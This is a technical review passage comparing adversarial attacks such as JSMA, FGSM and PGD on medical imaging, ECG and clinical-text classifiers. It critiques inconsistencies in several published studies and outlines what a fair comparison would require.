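Few clinical studies compare JSMA with other attacks, and those that do disagree about how effective it is. JSMA tied for first in a 2024 comparison on CT scans and ranked first in a 2025 study of medical images, heart recordings and clinical notes. In an earlier study of skin lesions, it did little damage.

### Skin lesions: JSMA far behind FGSM

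In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that do equally well on new images are also equally robust to attacks. They split 1,300 close-up photographs of skin lesions, in ten classes, evenly between training and testing. They attacked Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and the much smaller MobileNet with FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, but not PGD.

All the attacks were transfer attacks. The researchers made the altered images on independently trained copies of the three networks and tested each set on all three. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three source networks. The noise column shows the effect of random (Gaussian) noise.

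| Network attacked | Clean | Noise | FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 43.0% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 27.4% | 71.0% | 70.9% |

FGSM lowered accuracy by 19 to 53 percentage points and JSMA by 1 to 9. On two of the three networks, JSMA did less damage than random noise. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* shows in its full results that Inception-v3 was slightly more accurate on JSMA images made with another Inception-v3 (73.8%) than on clean images.

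The likely reason is that JSMA and DeepFool stop as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, so their images may lie only just beyond its decision boundary and fail to cross the target's, which is in a slightly different place. FGSM always takes its full step, even when a smaller one would be enough, which leaves more room for such differences. Paschali and colleagues did not report how often JSMA fooled the network it was computed on, so their results show that it transferred poorly but do not show that it is weak with full access.

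They also gave no ε for FGSM and no limit for JSMA. They did measure structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The altered images scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the originals, and the researchers adjusted the random noise to give the same similarity as the attacks. This makes the comparison with noise fairly even, but it doesn't show that FGSM and JSMA images were equally similar to the originals.

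A second comparison put a sparse attack at an even greater disadvantage. Apostolidis and Papakostas cite a study of a lung-screening dataset in which FGSM lowered accuracy by 36% and a one-pixel attack lowered it by only 2–3%. The FGSM attacker had full access to the model, while the one-pixel attacker had no access to gradients and could change only a single pixel.

### CT scans: JSMA tied for first

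*A Study on Adversarial Attack Techniques in Medical Imaging* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested four attack methods on a simulated CT-reading system that combined three networks, EfficientNet-B3, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The test used 100 CT images, and the table gives averages per image.

| Attack | Success rate | Size of change | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
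| FGSM | 64% | 1.52 | 2,604 | 8.2 |
| JSMA | 90% | 0.38 | 2.9 | 75.5 |
| DeepFool | 80% | 2.15 | 13,710 | 14.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 90% | 0.05 | 18 | 192.3 |

JSMA's 26-point lead over FGSM is too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 6 points with 100 images per attack. JSMA also needed to change only about three pixels, which would mean the system is extremely fragile.

But the two-page paper omits most of the details needed to interpret the ranking. It doesn't give ε, JSMA's step size or pixel limit, the target classes, the dataset's name, the diagnoses or the clean accuracy. It also doesn't define "size of change". If this is the L2 length on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and FGSM changed each altered pixel by the same amount, ε was about 0.03, or eight grey levels.

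The pixel counts are also odd. DeepFool changed 13,710 pixels on average, so the images must have had at least that many. FGSM normally changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient, except those already at the limit of their range, yet its count was less than a fifth of DeepFool's. Clipping can't easily explain the low count, because FGSM would brighten about half the pixels even in a black image. The researchers took their counts from difference images and may have missed small changes.

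DeepFool's result is also suspicious. The attack looks for a small L2 change that crosses the decision boundary, but its average change was 41 times the size of the Carlini and Wagner attack's. A gap that large suggests a problem with the settings or the code, which could also have affected the other attacks.

The comparison left out PGD, so it can't show whether FGSM failed because small changes to every pixel don't work on these scans or because it took only one step. In the ImageNet experiment by Dong and colleagues, ten smaller steps succeeded on every image that FGSM had failed on, so PGD might have matched JSMA's 90% here.

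### How much the pixel limit matters

JSMA's success rate depends heavily on how many pixels it may change. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, tested a faster variant of the attack on CIFAR-10. As they raised the limit from 2 pixels to 50, success rose from 26.0% to 69.5%. Researchers using the same code on the same network could therefore report that the attack usually fails or usually succeeds, depending on the limit they chose.

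Removing the limit gives JSMA a large advantage. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* compared a non-targeted variant without the limit to FGSM on three models. The variant succeeded on every input, while FGSM's best success rates on the three models were 93.2% (ε = 0.75), 88.2% (ε = 0.05) and 99.5% (ε = 0.9).

An attacker who may change any number of pixels by any amount can replace the whole image, so 100% success is not surprising. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, FGSM's budgets of 0.75 and 0.9 were hardly more restrictive, because either would let an attacker turn every image the same grey. FGSM's remaining failures would then be due to its single step, not its budget. The JSMA variant made smaller changes as measured by L0, L1 and L2, while FGSM made smaller changes by L∞ and was much faster. The paper notes that comparing attacks that minimise the same norm makes more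 sense.

### A CT and MRI study with no ranking

In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on the Efficiency of Interpretation and Use*, Vatian, Gusarova and colleagues used FGSM and JSMA on lung CT and brain MRI scans, but only to train a more robust network. They wanted to know whether ordinary noise in a scan could fool a network without any attacker.

For each kind of scan, they took one image that the network classified correctly with a probability of 0.72 and made 10,000 copies with random noise. They then counted the copies for which the probability fell below 0.5.

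| Training | CT copies misclassified | MRI copies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 285 |
| With a cap on each unit's output | 60 | 68 |
| With noisy images added | 21 | 26 |
| With FGSM and JSMA images added | 12 | 15 |

Adding the attacked images helped most, but the researchers used FGSM and JSMA together, so their separate contributions are unknown. Because the test used random noise, it doesn't show how well the trained network would resist FGSM or JSMA. The defences may also rank differently for other patients, since each kind of scan had only one source image.

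Three radiologists helped judge how visible the changes were. Two noisy CT images looked identical to them, although the network classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. Vatian and colleagues add that after the network was trained on attacked images, fooling it required a change 2.5 times as large in L2 norm, and that doctors could easily see a change of that size. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 12 copies that still fooled the network at the original noise level.

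### All three attacks in one study

Soberano and Condes (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare*, report results for FGSM, PGD and JSMA on clinical data. They describe four models: a convolutional network for 10,000 radiology images, a recurrent network (which reads a sequence step by step) for 5,000 ECGs, a transformer for 8,000 clinical notes, and an autoencoder for detecting anomalies in 6,000 scans. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over five trials.

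| Model | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging network | 29 ± 2% | 42 ± 2.5% | 52 ± 3% |
| ECG network | 18 ± 1.5% | 26 ± 2% | 33 ± 2% |
| Clinical-text transformer | 16 ± 1.2% | 21 ± 1.8% | 28 ± 1.5% |
| Autoencoder | 30 ± 2% | 38 ± 2.5% | not reported |

JSMA ranks first on all three models for which JSMA results are reported, and the 95% confidence intervals for the three attacks don't overlap on any of these models. If these are real measurements, variation between trials doesn't explain the ranking.

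The "success rate" seems to be the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. JSMA cut the imaging network's accuracy from 92% to 40%, a drop of 52 points. Measured as a share of the inputs the network first classified correctly, the success rate would be 52/92, or about 57%. Using percentage points doesn't change how the attacks rank on any one model, but it makes models with different clean accuracies harder to compare.

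### Figures that don't fit together

The paper's error rates contradict its accuracies. Soberano and Condes write that attacks on the radiology models raised the false negative rate by up to 18% and the false positive rate by up to 12%. For a yes/no diagnosis, the loss of accuracy is a weighted average of these two increases:

loss of accuracy = share with disease × rise in false negatives + share without disease × rise in false positives

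If half the patients have the disease, the loss is at most 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 12 = 15 points, and no mix of patients can bring it above 18. The reported losses are 29, 42 and 52 points. A task with several diagnoses could allow larger losses, because confusing one disease with another might count as neither kind of error, but the paper doesn't describe such a task.

The abstract's figures also differ from the table's. For PGD, the abstract reports a 42% fall in performance for the ECG network, but the table lists 26% for that network and 42% for the imaging network. For clinical text under FGSM, the abstract reports a 30% fall and the table 16%. The body of the paper repeats the 42% figure for ECGs and adds a confidence interval, so the discrepancy is not limited to the abstract. The body also describes FGSM and PGD as more effective against the ECG network, although the table shows that both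 did more damage to the imaging network.

Some of these figures might be relative falls, but the two for the text model can't both be. If the ECG network started at 62% accuracy, a loss of 26 points would be a 42% fall. For the text model, the discussion gives a 30% fall under both FGSM and PGD, while the table gives losses of 16 and 21 points. The same model would have had to start at 53% accuracy for the FGSM figure and 70% for the PGD figure.

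The statistics for JSMA on the imaging network have a similar problem. Soberano and Condes report an effect size (Cohen's d, a difference divided by its typical spread) of 3.21. A 52-point drop with a spread of about 3 points would give an effect size of about 17. An effect size of 3.21 would require a spread of about 16 points.

The results for defences are harder still to explain. The next table gives the mean accuracies.

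| Defence | Before attack | Under attack | After defence | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75% | 62% | 89% | 14 points |
| Gradient masking | 78% | 65% | 85% | 7 points |
| Randomized smoothing | 73% | 59% | 88% | 15 points |
| Lipschitz constraints | 80% | 68% | 90% | 10 points |

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and averages the model's outputs, while Lipschitz constraints limit how quickly the output can change with the input. With every defence, accuracy ended higher than it had been before the attack, and the reported gain is the difference between those two figures. A defence that raised a diagnostic model's accuracy by 7 to 15 points would be worth using even without any attacks. In the December 2025 skin-lesion study, however, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of all five networks.

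These gains seem to contradict the discussion section, according to which no defence fully restored baseline sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). For a yes/no diagnosis, accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so if both stayed below their original levels, accuracy must have too.

It is also unclear which attack the defences were tested against. It lowered accuracy by only 12 to 14 points, while the smallest loss in the first table was 16 points, so the result can't be an average over the attacks and models in that table either.

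### Missing settings

Soberano and Condes give no ε, number of steps, JSMA limit or dataset name. They give formulas for FGSM and PGD but never define JSMA, so readers can't tell whether it used logits or probabilities, or whether it targeted a particular wrong class. They also don't explain why they report no JSMA result for the autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its input and usually has no class outputs, which JSMA needs to compute its saliency map.

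They also don't explain how they applied the attacks to text. A clinical note consists of words, and FGSM can't add 0.01 to a word. A transformer first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and FGSM could alter those numbers. But the altered list usually wouldn't correspond to any word, so the attacker couldn't type it into a record. Replacing it with the nearest real word would give a valid note, but the change could then be much larger than ε allows.

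The missing ε matters most for the ranking on images. White-box PGD succeeded on nearly every image in several of the eye, chest and skin experiments, even at budgets of about one grey level. In this study, the imaging network lost only 42 points under PGD. If PGD had a very small budget or too few steps, a modest increase in either could have put it ahead of JSMA. JSMA's 52-point drop would also change with its pixel limit.

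The discussion also wrongly credits Finlayson and colleagues with finding that JSMA caused drastic failures in diagnostic networks. Their experiments used PGD and adversarial patches, as Vatian and colleagues note.

In their limitations, Soberano and Condes write that the study rests mainly on "theoretical models and simulated success rates" rather than real patient data. But the methods section describes ECGs from clinical repositories and anonymised clinical notes, which are real patient data. "Simulated" may mean only that the researchers played the attacker, as they do in nearly all such studies. If the success rates themselves were simulated, they can't serve as evidence for any ranking.

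The general finding that undefended clinical models are vulnerable still holds, but mostly because better-documented studies have also shown it. PGD's lead over FGSM also agrees with the white-box image experiments. No other clinical work supports JSMA's lead over PGD. That lead could still be real, since JSMA is a powerful attack when given a generous limit, but this study is weak evidence for it.

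### Requirements for a fair three-way test

A fair test would run FGSM, PGD and JSMA on the same trained model and the same patients. The attacker would need the same access each time, either to the model's own gradients or to the same surrogate. The attacks should also have the same goal, so if JSMA has to produce a particular wrong diagnosis, FGSM and PGD should too.

Using the same patients also lets researchers compare which scans each attack fails on, as well as how many. Suppose PGD and JSMA each fool a model on 90 of 100 scans. They may have failed on the same ten scans or on different ones. If the failures don't overlap, an attacker with both methods could fool the model on all 100.

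A study that ranks attacks needs to report the model's accuracy before the attack and define a successful attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports both accuracy and a "fooling ratio", the share of images whose predicted label changes. An attack that turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one raises both figures, so the fooling ratio alone doesn't show how many changed predictions did harm.

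*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, shows why clean accuracy is needed to interpret attack success. It tested seven networks on four medical datasets with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box success on the convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% across these budgets, and the preprint concludes that success is largely independent of the size of the change. But the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, so they would probably have misclassified most of the scans without any attack. If those errors count as successes, the rate would be high at every budget.

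### Damage curves, visibility and running time

Testing the attacks at a single ε and a single pixel limit can't settle the ranking, because the two budgets have no common unit and matching them by L2 length would also be arbitrary. In the toy clinical model, which has weights (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and a bias of −1.5, the choice of budgets can decide the result. The patient from the earlier examples has a score of 0.5. A second patient with the disease has the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8) and a score of 2.4.

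| Attack | First patient's score | Second patient's score | Diagnoses reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.025 | 0 of 2 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.1 | −0.25 | 1.65 | 1 of 2 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.35 | −2.125 | −0.225 | 2 of 2 |
| JSMA, one value lowered to zero | −1.5 | −1.2 | 2 of 2 |

At ε = 0.05, JSMA looks far stronger than the other two attacks, and at 0.35 all three are equal. JSMA would reverse every diagnosis of disease that this model makes because it is allowed to set the first lab value, the most important one, to zero. The score then can't rise above 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. A doctor would probably notice that the value had been erased.

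A fair test would therefore plot accuracy against ε for FGSM and for PGD, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans over budgets from 0.01 to 10. For JSMA, it would plot accuracy against the number of altered features and state the size of each alteration.

A measure of visibility could then link the two kinds of curve. A drop in accuracy means little if the attack destroys the image. In a mammogram study cited by Apostolidis and Papakostas, for example, FGSM lowered accuracy by up to 30%, but similarity to the original (SSIM) fell below 0.2. Automatic scores like SSIM are easy to report, but they average over the whole image, so an X-ray with a few added white dots could score well even if a radiologist would notice them.

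Clinicians could judge this directly, as they did for the smoothed heart recordings, by trying to pick the altered image from each pair. The researchers could set each attack's budget so that clinicians succeed equally often, say 60% of the time, and compare the damage at those budgets.

The test should also report how many gradients each attack computes and how long each takes on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues measured about 12 milliseconds per image for non-targeted JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 61 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for medical classifiers, the attack ran out of memory on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

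A faster variant of JSMA computes two gradients instead of the full Jacobian, one to suppress the current class and one to favour the others, and it selects single pixels instead of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.34 milliseconds and, with a limit of eight pixels, succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 43.8% for JSMA. On ImageNet photographs, it took about 8 milliseconds and succeeded 54.9% of the time with a limit of 196 pixels. Comparing it with FGSM and PGD on full-size medical images is therefore practical, although the comparison would rank this variant and not the original JSMA.
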